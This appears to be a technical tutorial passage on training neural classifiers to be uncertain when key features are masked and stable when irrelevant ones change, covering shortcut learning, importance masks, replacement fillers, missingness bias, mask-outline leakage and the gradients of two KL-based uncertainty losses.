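# Training classifiers to be uncertain without key features and stable when irrelevant ones change

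## Background: what a classifier should do when the evidence is missing

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability for every class. They often stay confident after someone removes the part of the input that justified the label, and they often change their answer when something irrelevant changes. Researchers have tried to correct both faults by adding terms to the quantity that training minimizes. One term, the uncertainty objective, pushes the predicted probabilities toward being equal when the evidence is missing. The other, the invariance objective, penalizes changes in the prediction when only irrelevant parts of the input change.

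Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds, such as gulls and pelicans, from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear on water and 95% of the land birds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. On the test set, an ordinarily trained network was 60.0% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. Its average accuracy was 97.3% when each combination was weighted by its share of the training set.

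Here the bird is the key feature, the part of the image that justifies the label, and the background is an irrelevant feature. An importance mask *e* marks each part of an input *x* as key or irrelevant. Applying the mask gives two partial inputs, $x_e$, which keeps only the bird, and $x_u$, which keeps only the background. A replacement function fills in the removed part of each, for instance with zeros.

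*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) states the two demands for models that answer questions about images. Given only unimportant features, a model should spread its probability almost evenly over the classes. When unimportant features change, its output should stay the same. Neither demand implies the other. A classifier could identify every bird by its shape, whatever the background, and still answer "land bird" with high confidence when the image contains no bird. Another could be uncertain about an empty lake but classify any bird by whether there is a lake behind it.

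### Probabilities, entropy and divergence

A neural network first computes a score $z_k$ for each of the *C* classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives three classes (duck, gull and sparrow) scores of 4.585, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 98, 1 and 1, so the softmax probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability, here 0.98. Because the probabilities always sum to one, a softmax over bird classes has no separate output for "no bird". The closest it can come is the uniform distribution, one third for each class.

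Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the distribution 0.98/0.01/0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. The uniform distribution over three classes has the maximum entropy, log 3 (1.10).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. If *U* is the uniform distribution and *p* is the confident prediction above, KL(*U*, *p*) is 1.98 and KL(*p*, *U*) is 0.99. KL(*p*, *U*) equals log *C* − *H*(*p*), so it can never exceed log *C*, while KL(*U*, *p*) grows without limit as any class probability in *p* approaches zero.

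### Why ordinary training secures neither demand

Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\log p_y$, where *y* is the correct class. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.02 if the image shows a duck and 4.61 if it shows a gull. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predictions match the true distribution of labels given the input. This match is for whole inputs like those in the training data, and a classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label there.

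Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background. A classifier with no information assigns probability 0.5 to each class and has an average loss of 0.693. A classifier that uses only the background, and assigns probability 0.95 to the bird usually found there, has an average loss of 0.199. The background alone is therefore enough to achieve more than two thirds of the possible reduction in loss. If 99% of each kind appeared on their usual background, the best classifier using only the background would have a loss of 0.056, and at 100% its loss would be zero.

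*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for models that answer questions about images. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall, and the gap equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the wording of the question already mostly determines the answer, the gap is tiny, and more data of the same kind will not widen it.

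A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why the usual tests miss shortcuts. These tests measure in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on test data drawn like the training data, and the background-only classifier is right 95% of the time on such data. Its out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data drawn differently, is only 50% on a test set with evenly split backgrounds. The paper also describes how networks fail to meet each demand. They miss a cow on a beach, and they may label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

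Still, the bird alone determines the label in Waterbirds, so a classifier that used only the bird could bring the loss to zero. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies why training doesn't find that solution, using artificial inputs of 300 numbers each. One number equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is a shortcut, +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such inputs classified all of them correctly but scored under 40% on test data in which the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

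The margin, which is the model's score multiplied by the true label, explains the dependence on the shortcut. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient training with cross-entropy moves toward the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut is ten times as large as the reliable feature, so a small weight on it produces a large margin for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label. Small weights on the noise are then enough to memorize the rest. Together, these weights are smaller than those of any solution that depends mainly on the reliable feature. The proof covers linear models with a sufficiently large shortcut and enough noise dimensions, but Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence in trained neural networks.

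Larger training sets have not solved the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, tends to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" when the background contains railway tracks, whatever the object. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) found that CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 still associated birds with their backgrounds, with about 51% accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group before any further training. Their method of training on random backgrounds raised this above 90%.

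The failure on inputs without evidence has a simpler cause. Cross-entropy is averaged over the training inputs, and every Waterbirds image contains a bird, so the classifier's output for an empty lake doesn't affect the loss. Ahmed and colleagues make this their second proposition, and suggest that a model without the evidence answers as though it had the image that most likely goes with the question. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) had given much the same explanation for language models that stayed confident after input reduction, which deletes the least important words one by one. They said the models had not been trained to lower their confidence on such inputs.

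However, an input that looks meaningless to people may still contain evidence about the label. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took small photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark and masked all but the 5% of pixels that best preserved a network's prediction. People could make out nothing meaningful in what remained, but the networks were as accurate as on full images and slightly more confident. The selection procedure partly explains this result, and a second network of the same design classified only 25.8% of one network's subsets correctly. But new networks trained only on such subsets did almost as well as the original networks on the matching subsets of unseen test images. The remaining pixels therefore carried statistical information about the label in that benchmark. Calling them irrelevant is a judgement about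 what ought to justify a label, which cannot be derived from the training data.

Much larger systems have the same fault. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without attaching an image. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Because these models write free text, they could have said that the image was missing, which a classifier with a softmax over bird classes cannot do.

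### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

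Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

Training with cross-entropy tends to make networks overconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further just by becoming more confident. For example, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.98 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.020 to 0.001. The networks they tested in 2017 were markedly overconfident, but Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites evidence that some recent designs are among the best calibrated. Lane also warns that overconfidence in one group of inputs can cancel underconfidence in another within the same confidence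 bin.

A classifier can be well calibrated on ordinary test data and still meet neither demand. The background-only classifier always has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time in distribution, so its ECE there is zero. On evenly split backgrounds it is just as confident but right only half the time, so its ECE is 0.45. Removing evidence can also damage calibration. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), replacing an image with a written description lowered a vision-language model's accuracy from 88.29% to 72.30% and left its confidence severely miscalibrated.

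### The general form of the training loss

The remedy is to put the missing cases into the loss. In general form:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda_{\mathrm{unc}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U, p(x_u)\bigr) + \lambda_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x), p(x')\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second compares the prediction on the input without its key features with the uniform distribution. In the third, *x′* is a copy of *x* with the same key features and altered irrelevant ones. The two weights λ set how much each added term counts. Ying and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind with two further terms. A sufficiency objective trains the model to predict the correct label when only the key features remain, and an alignment objective trains the model's own importance scores to match human ones.

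The table gives the value of each term for five imaginary bird classifiers, assuming, as before, two equally common classes and a 95% match. The altered copy has the opposite background.

| Classifier | Task loss | Uncertainty term | Invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 0.20 | 0.83 | 2.65 |
| Uses the background, but only if a bird is present | 0.20 | 0 | 2.65 |
| Uses only the bird, and answers "land bird" at 0.95 if there is none | about 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
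| Always assigns 0.5 to each class | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the bird, and is unsure if there is none | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and last classifiers have the same task loss, and the first and last differ by only 0.20. With both weights set to 1, the difference in total loss between the first and last grows to 3.68. The fourth row shows the danger of very large weights, because a classifier that has learned nothing satisfies both added terms perfectly and only the task loss penalizes it.

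Researchers also use the uncertainty loss to detect unfamiliar data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trained classifiers toward the uniform distribution on whole inputs from other datasets, with a loss weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. An image from another dataset can differ from the training data in every respect, so a classifier can meet that target by recognizing that the input is unfamiliar. A bird photograph with the bird masked out still contains the familiar lake. The loss is meant to stop the classifier from treating the lake as evidence, but the classifier might instead learn to recognize the mask. Similarly, when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies.

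The general loss doesn't specify which features count as key, or whether a person or an algorithm marks them. It also leaves open the choice of replacement function. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) tried grey, random noise, shuffled pixels, tiles copied from the background, and inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap. The target need not be uniform over all the classes. Chang and colleagues also tested a loss that only lowers the probability of the original class, and another that spreads probability evenly over the remaining classes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest class frequencies as a possible target when some classes are much more common than others. The invariance term requires a choice of which changes should leave the prediction the same, such as replacing the lake with noise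 or with a forest cut from another photograph.

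## Choosing the key features and removing them

Both objectives need an importance mask for every training input and a replacement function for the parts the mask removes. A mistake in either changes what the classifier learns. For example, if the mask marks the lake as key instead of the bird, the uncertainty objective trains the classifier to be uncertain about images of a bird without a lake.

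### Where importance masks come from

People can mark the key features of an image in several ways. A bounding box takes a few seconds to draw but includes some background in its corners. A segmentation follows the object's outline, so it is more exact but takes longer to draw. In mouse-tracking, people see a blurred image and a question, and sharpen regions with the mouse until they can answer. The sharpened regions include places where people looked and found nothing, and omit whatever they could make out through the blur.

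The cost limits how many images have masks. Chang and colleagues had boxes for about 45,000 ImageNet photographs. When they added more photographs without boxes to the training set, their method's advantage over ordinary training shrank.

For text, word counts are almost free. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, scored words by TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one class and absent from the others. They joined all the documents of each class *c* into one long document $X_c$ and gave each word *t* the score

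$$s(t) = \max_c\ \mathrm{tf}(t, X_c)\,\log\frac{C}{C_t}$$

Here $C_t$ is the number of classes in which the word appears, and tf rises from 0.5 to 1 with the word's frequency. The formula tends to score rare words too highly. With 50 classes, a word that occurs once in a single class scores at least 0.5 × log 50, or 1.96, while a word found in ten classes scores at most log 5, or 1.61, however common it is. On Amazon reviews of 50 product types, the method picked uninformative words such as "305" and "forerunner".

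Moon and colleagues also tried choosing words by their attention weights, which measure how strongly a language model draws on each word. This method requires training a model first, but it picked more sensible words, such as "watch" and "chips".

With an uncertainty objective, keywords chosen at random achieved nearly half of the gain from keywords chosen by attention. Moon and colleagues tested how well a classifier separates familiar from unfamiliar reviews, using a score (AUROC) that is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. Ordinary training gave 80.6%. Adding the uncertainty objective gave 81.5% with random keywords, 82.5% with TF-IDF and 82.6% with attention. The choice of keywords had more effect on a different loss, which trained the model to reconstruct masked keywords from their context. That loss gave 80.5% with random keywords, 81.3% with TF-IDF and 83.3% with attention.

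Masks can also come from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel or word would change the model's output and take one extra pass through the network to compute. LIME, a popular alternative, masks random parts of an input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Such scores can be poor guides even to which features the model itself uses. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, looked for small sets of words that would preserve a text classifier's prediction. With the same amount of compute, LIME did worse than random search in 9 of 10 comparisons.

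### The circularity of asking a biased model

A more accurate attribution method would not solve the main problem. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier relies on the lake in the background. A perfect attribution method would mark the lake as key, and all three objectives would then strengthen this shortcut. The sufficiency objective would reward predicting the correct label from the lake alone, the uncertainty objective would penalize confidence when only the bird is visible, and the invariance objective would penalize changing the prediction when the bird changes.

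One solution is to treat whatever the first model relies on as suspect. Moon and colleagues treated keywords this way, because a classifier that assigns every text containing "apple" to the company Apple will misclassify a sentence about eating an apple. They therefore counted the context as the real evidence and trained the model to be uncertain when the context was masked and mostly keywords remained.

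*MaskTune* (2022) applies the same idea to images, masking the features a first model relied on most so that further training uses others. On a biased version of the MNIST handwritten digits, it reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for random masking. But the method cannot distinguish shortcuts from good features, so if the first model recognizes cows by their heads, MaskTune masks the heads. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%.

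Another approach trains a second network to produce the masks. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) rewards this network when a classifier predicts the right class from the part of the image the mask keeps and has high entropy on the rest. These are the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives, used here to train the masking network. If the classifier is fixed, the masking network can exploit its quirks without finding the object. Phang and colleagues therefore also used a pool of classifiers that continued to train on masked images. The share of images in which the resulting box missed the object fell from 35.7% to 33.4%.

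Using a pool of models removes the quirks of any single model, but not a shortcut that every model learns from the same data, such as the water behind most water birds. Ruling out that shortcut takes outside information, such as a box a person draws around the bird or a second dataset with different backgrounds.

### What each replacement function erases, leaves and adds

Once the mask *e* is chosen, with 1 for key features and 0 for the rest, the two partial inputs are

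$$x_u = (1-e)\odot x + e\odot\hat{x}, \qquad x_e = e\odot x + (1-e)\odot\hat{x}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the filler and ⊙ multiplies element by element. No filler is neutral.

| Filler | Erases | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value (black, grey, average colour) | Most of the content | Pixels already close to that value, and the outline | A flat patch with sharp edges |
| Random noise | All the original values | The outline | A texture rare in photographs |
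| Shuffled pixels | Shapes and textures | The object's colours in their original proportions, and the outline | Noise in those colours |
| Blur | Fine detail | Rough shape and colour | A soft patch |
| Tiles of background | The object | The outline of the filled region | Seams, repetition and extra background |
| Inpainting | The original pixels | Whatever the surroundings make predictable | Faint boundaries, and sometimes a new object |
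| Dropped image patches | The patches | The positions of the other patches | A shorter input |
| Dropped words | The words | The order of the other words | Broken grammar |
| A special mask token | The words | Their number and positions | A symbol that may be new to the classifier |

The simplest way to remove a feature is to fill its pixels with a constant value. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that filling with the average colour barely changes pixels that were already close to average. Blurring avoids the sharp edges of a constant fill but may not destroy the information. For noise, Chang and colleagues added independent noise for each pixel to a smooth random variation, which gave the filler both coarse and fine structure. For tiling, they copied the largest rectangle of background that didn't touch the object. In their experiments, tiling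 reduced accuracy on changed backgrounds, while inpainting improved it.

Inpainting looks the most natural, but a generative model asked to fill in a dog's missing snout may draw another snout, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) note in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The uncertainty objective would then penalize confidence on an image that still shows the key feature. Inpainting didn't help Phang and colleagues either. With their pool of classifiers, the localization error was 33.2% without a filler, 34.2% with blur, and 33.6% and 38.7% with two inpainting models.

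The method of removing words from text affects a model's accuracy, even though simply deleting a word seems easy. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on the standard language models BERT and RoBERTa, removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Ordinary models lost the least accuracy when a mask token replaced each word or the attention mechanism skipped it. Setting the word's internal vector to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words required the most computation and was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

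### Missingness bias

These losses may occur because the evidence is gone or because the filler misleads a classifier that never saw it in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the second effect missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

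A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel, so Jain and colleagues blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels. A vision transformer first cuts the image into such squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could leave out the unwanted ones.

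As more squares turned black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, whatever the photograph showed. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image covered, most predictions had little to do with its content. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

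This comparison changes both the network and the removal method, but Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black squares. With them, ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, though dropping the tokens worked better than blacking out the squares. For ResNet-50, filling the squares with other colours or random pixels was about as bad as black. Blur was less harmful, partly because people could still roughly recognize some fully blurred images.

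The bias also affects importance masks made by removing features. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

Masking can also bias transformers' predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. The paper measures missingness bias as the KL divergence between how often a model predicts each class on masked inputs and on the originals. XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data, has built-in support for missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two of the three medical datasets.

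Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear transformation to its output scores. It often matched or beat retraining the whole model on masked inputs. However, they fit the transformation so that each masked input gets the class the model predicted for the full input, even when 15 of 16 image patches are missing. This target suits a tool for explaining predictions, but it is wrong for the uncertainty objective whenever the missing patches held the key features.

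Training on masked inputs is a direct way to reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares missing, its predictions became much more stable. Hase and colleagues trained on text with only a random 5% to 50% of the words kept, along with the original label. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points on masked text and fell by an average of 0.7 points on ordinary text, and the differences between fillers almost disappeared. Both objectives also put masked inputs into training, so they should reduce missingness bias too, but the classifier could also learn from the mask itself.

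### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to skip a region. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the image:

1. Before each layer, it erases the masked region and fills a narrow band inside the region's edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values. The band is as wide as the layer's filter, so the filter doesn't meet a sudden jump to zero.
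2. After each layer, it updates the mask. A position counts as visible if any part of its input was visible.
3. Near the end, where the network averages over all positions, it averages over the visible ones only.

They tested the method on an ordinary ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, removing more and more of each image in random order, most important parts first, or least important parts first. They recorded accuracy and class entropy, which is the entropy of the predicted class frequencies over the whole test set. Class entropy falls when predictions are concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze". The table shows the results for removing squares of 16 × 16 pixels, with each measure averaged over all amounts of removal, from none of the image to all of it.

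| Order of removal | Measure | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Random | Class entropy | 2.57 | 3.29 | 5.65 |
| Most important first | Accuracy | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Most important first | Class entropy | 4.57 | 4.81 | 5.78 |
| Least important first | Accuracy | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Least important first | Class entropy | 5.41 | 5.64 | 5.88 |

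Layer masking kept accuracy above 70% when half of the squares were removed at random. In the black and grey columns, random removal unexpectedly hurt accuracy more than removing the most important squares first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered missing squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the important squares tend to form one block. Under layer masking, removing the most important squares first hurt more, as expected.

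Layer masking's advantage was smaller for regions that follow the image's contours. For one such method of dividing the image, accuracy under random removal was 0.347 with black, 0.418 with grey and 0.542 with layer masking. Most of the benefit came from the band of averaged values. Averaged over all the ways of dividing and ordering, accuracy was 0.440 with grey and 0.560 with layer masking, but only 0.450 when zeros replaced the band. The sharp edge of the hole therefore seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy.

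### Outlines that reveal the object

A classifier may recognise masked sunglasses from the shape of the mask. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, masked the object along its exact outline, and measured accuracy. They then cut the mask into four pieces, moved each piece to the opposite corner, and measured accuracy again. The broken mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer has the object's shape. If accuracy is unusually high under the intact mask compared with the broken one, the classifier is probably using the outline.

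Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy under intact masks and the highest under broken ones, so it depended least on the outline. With black and grey fills, the outline helped most for distinctive shapes such as sunglasses and obelisks. The fill colour also helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey, but a black mask often led the network to mistake a prairie grouse for a black grouse. The test is imperfect because a broken mask uncovers parts of the object, and some fillers make those parts easier to use than others.

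Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the leak mathematically. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the label *y*, the mask *e* and the filled image $x_u$:

$$I(x_u; y) = I(x_u; y \mid e) + I(e; y) - I(e; y \mid x_u)$$

The left side is all the information the filled image gives about the label. On the right, the first term is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, the second is what the mask gives on its own, and the third is what the mask still adds once the filled image is known. If the filler is easy to recognize, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the information in the mask.

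Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally likely, and a grey patch covers the object. The mask reveals the answer completely, so the second term is 1 bit, the other two are zero, and covering the object has removed no information about the label.

The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only masks from standard attribution methods, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Masks made by an algorithm can therefore leak too, as human outlines can. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still cites this leak as its reason for adding Rong and colleagues' test to the standard ones.

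If a removed object's outline still identifies its class, the uncertainty objective trains the classifier to make uniform predictions despite that evidence. The classifier can learn to do this by ignoring outlines, which may be useful in ordinary photographs. The sufficiency objective has the opposite problem, since a bird has a clearer silhouette on a plain grey background than in a forest. Chang and colleagues avoided exact outlines by removing objects with rectangular boxes, but a box still reveals an object's size and proportions and also removes some of the background.

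Rong and colleagues propose hiding the mask by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adding a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. A small network trained to find the filled pixels made almost no errors when the filler was a constant colour, but many more with this method.

### Fillers that become cues

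That small network also shows how easily a classifier could reduce its uncertainty loss without learning anything about birds or lakes. The network had only three layers, and most classifiers have many more. A classifier could learn to detect the grey patch, output the uniform distribution whenever it finds one, and still use the background in every other image. Its uncertainty loss would then be zero, because it would be uncertain about every masked image.

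Networks adapt to particular fillers. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested EfficientNet and MobileNet, whose original training had included grey patches. When random squares were removed from the images, EfficientNet's average accuracy was 0.661 with grey filler and 0.252 with black, and MobileNet's was 0.621 and 0.272. A ResNet-50 trained with grey patches did better, at 0.723 and 0.651, so what a network learns from one colour sometimes carries over to another. Even this ResNet-50 seemed to use the outline for some classes, including sunglasses.

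Inpainting can leave a cue too. *NearID* (2026) trains a model to recognize whether two images show the same object, using inpainted lookalikes on identical backgrounds as negative examples. To stop the model from rejecting lookalikes by their inpainting boundaries, the method blacks out the background in some images of every kind, including 60% of the lookalikes. A version trained without this step did equally well on full images, at about 99%, but on the objects alone its agreement with a reference measure was 0.391, compared with 0.641 for the version trained with it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the boundaries from that of the backgrounds, but it shows that a test on full images can miss the problem.

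The most direct remedy is to make the presence of a mask uninformative. If the same filler covers the bird in some training images and part of the background in others, and the images with masked backgrounds keep their normal label, the classifier can't set its confidence just by detecting the filler. Varying the filler also helps keep the classifier from memorizing it. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) uses a new random fill colour for every video, on the grounds that a single colour might not be useful for learning.

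### Practical checks

Two tests that need little compute can expose these problems. Before training the main classifier, one can fit a small classifier to the masks alone. If it predicts the labels much better than chance, the mask outlines reveal the label, and boxes or a less visible filler may be safer. One can also train a second small network to locate the filled pixels. If it finds them easily, the main classifier could too.

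After training, the first test covers an irrelevant region with the usual filler and leaves the key features visible. Confidence should stay high. If it drops sharply, the classifier is reacting to the mask. The second test removes the key features using fillers that were not used in training, such as noise or inpainting if the training filler was grey. If the classifier becomes confident again, it had learned to respond to the old filler. Repeating this test with masks of random shape, or with masks taken from other images and enlarged to cover the object, shows whether the mask's outline affects the classifier's confidence.

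The importance masks need a separate random-supervision control, which repeats the whole training with random masks of the same size. Only improvement beyond that control is evidence that the choice of key features mattered.

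## The uncertainty objective: pushing predictions toward uniform on masked inputs

The uncertainty objective can use either KL divergence, KL(*U*, *p*) or KL(*p*, *U*). Both push the prediction *p* toward the uniform distribution *U*, but they correct a very confident classifier at very different speeds.

### The two losses and their gradients

Training changes a network's scores in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient with respect to each score $z_j$ shows what a loss does. Let *p* be the prediction on the masked input $x_u$. The softmax formula turns the first loss into

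$$\mathrm{KL}(U,p) = -\log C - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k = \log\sum_i \exp(z_i) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k z_k - \log C$$

The derivative of the first term on the right is $p_j$ and that of the second is −1/*C*, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(U,p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{C}$$

Each training step on a masked input lowers the score of any class whose probability is above 1/*C* and raises the rest. The gradient is identical to that of ordinary cross-entropy with the label split equally among all *C* classes.

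The second loss equals log *C* − *H*(*p*). Since log *C* is a constant, minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing entropy. Raising $z_j$ changes $p_j$ at the rate $p_j(1-p_j)$ and every other $p_k$ at the rate $-p_k p_j$. Putting these rates into the derivative of $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p,U)}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,\bigl(\log p_j + H(p)\bigr)$$

For the duck, gull and sparrow classifier with *p* = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the first gradient on the duck score is 0.98 − 0.333, or about 0.65. The second uses log 0.98, which is −0.020, and the entropy, which is 0.112, giving 0.98 × (−0.020 + 0.112), or about 0.09. The next table gives both gradients for other confidence levels, with the two remaining classes equally likely.

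| Probability of "duck" | Gradient of KL(*U*, *p*) | Gradient of KL(*p*, *U*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.998 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Near the uniform distribution the two losses behave alike. As confidence approaches 1, the gradient of KL(*U*, *p*) levels off at 1 − 1/*C*, while that of the entropy form falls to zero. If the three scores were adjusted directly with a step size of 1, five steps on KL(*U*, *p*) would lower the duck probability from 0.98 to 0.52, while five on the entropy form would lower it only to 0.95. The slower change may be an advantage when masks are unreliable. If an inpainting model has drawn the duck back in, the classifier is right to be confident, and the entropy form reduces that confidence less.

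The uncertainty loss can reduce a model's reliance on the background. For example, suppose a two-class model scores "water bird" by adding 1 for the bird's shape and 3 for a lake. On a photograph of a gull over a lake, the score is 4 and the probability of "water bird" is 0.982. The task loss raises both weights, but its gradient is only 0.018. With the gull masked, the score is 3 and the probability is 0.953, so KL(*U*, *p*) lowers the lake weight with a gradient of 0.453. The entropy form also lowers it, with a gradient of 0.136, which is still much larger than the task loss's gradient. Neither form changes the weight on the bird's shape, because the masked image contains no bird.

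Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, compared the two forms on ordinary, unmasked inputs, where the losses discourage overconfidence in general and compete with the task loss on the same example. In this setting, the first form is equivalent to label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 7.04% with neither loss, 6.89% with label smoothing and 6.77% with the entropy form. On a speech recognition benchmark, the error rate was 23.2% with neither loss, 21.6% with label smoothing and 22.0% with the entropy form.

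In *Deep Interpretable Classification and Weakly-Supervised Segmentation of Histology Images via Max-Min Uncertainty*, Belharbi, Rony and colleagues (2020) applied both forms to masked tissue images. One network marked the region that mattered for diagnosis, and another classified the image from that region and learned to be uncertain about the rest. On colon tissue, a score out of 100 for finding the irrelevant region rose from 49.2 without the uncertainty loss to 61.8 with the entropy form and 62.0 with KL(*U*, *p*). This near tie is weak evidence that the forms are interchangeable, because the loss weight was one ten-millionth and the size of either gradient could hardly have mattered.

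### Cutting a question down to one word

Feng and colleagues developed an early version of the uncertainty objective for language models, with masked inputs that came from the model itself. Their procedure, input reduction, defines the importance of a word $x_i$ as the fall in the probability of the predicted label *y* when the word is gone:

$$g(x_i) = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-i})$$

Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated all the values at once from the gradient. They repeatedly deleted the least important word and recomputed the values for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. To find shorter inputs, they used beam search, which follows several promising sequences of deletions at once.

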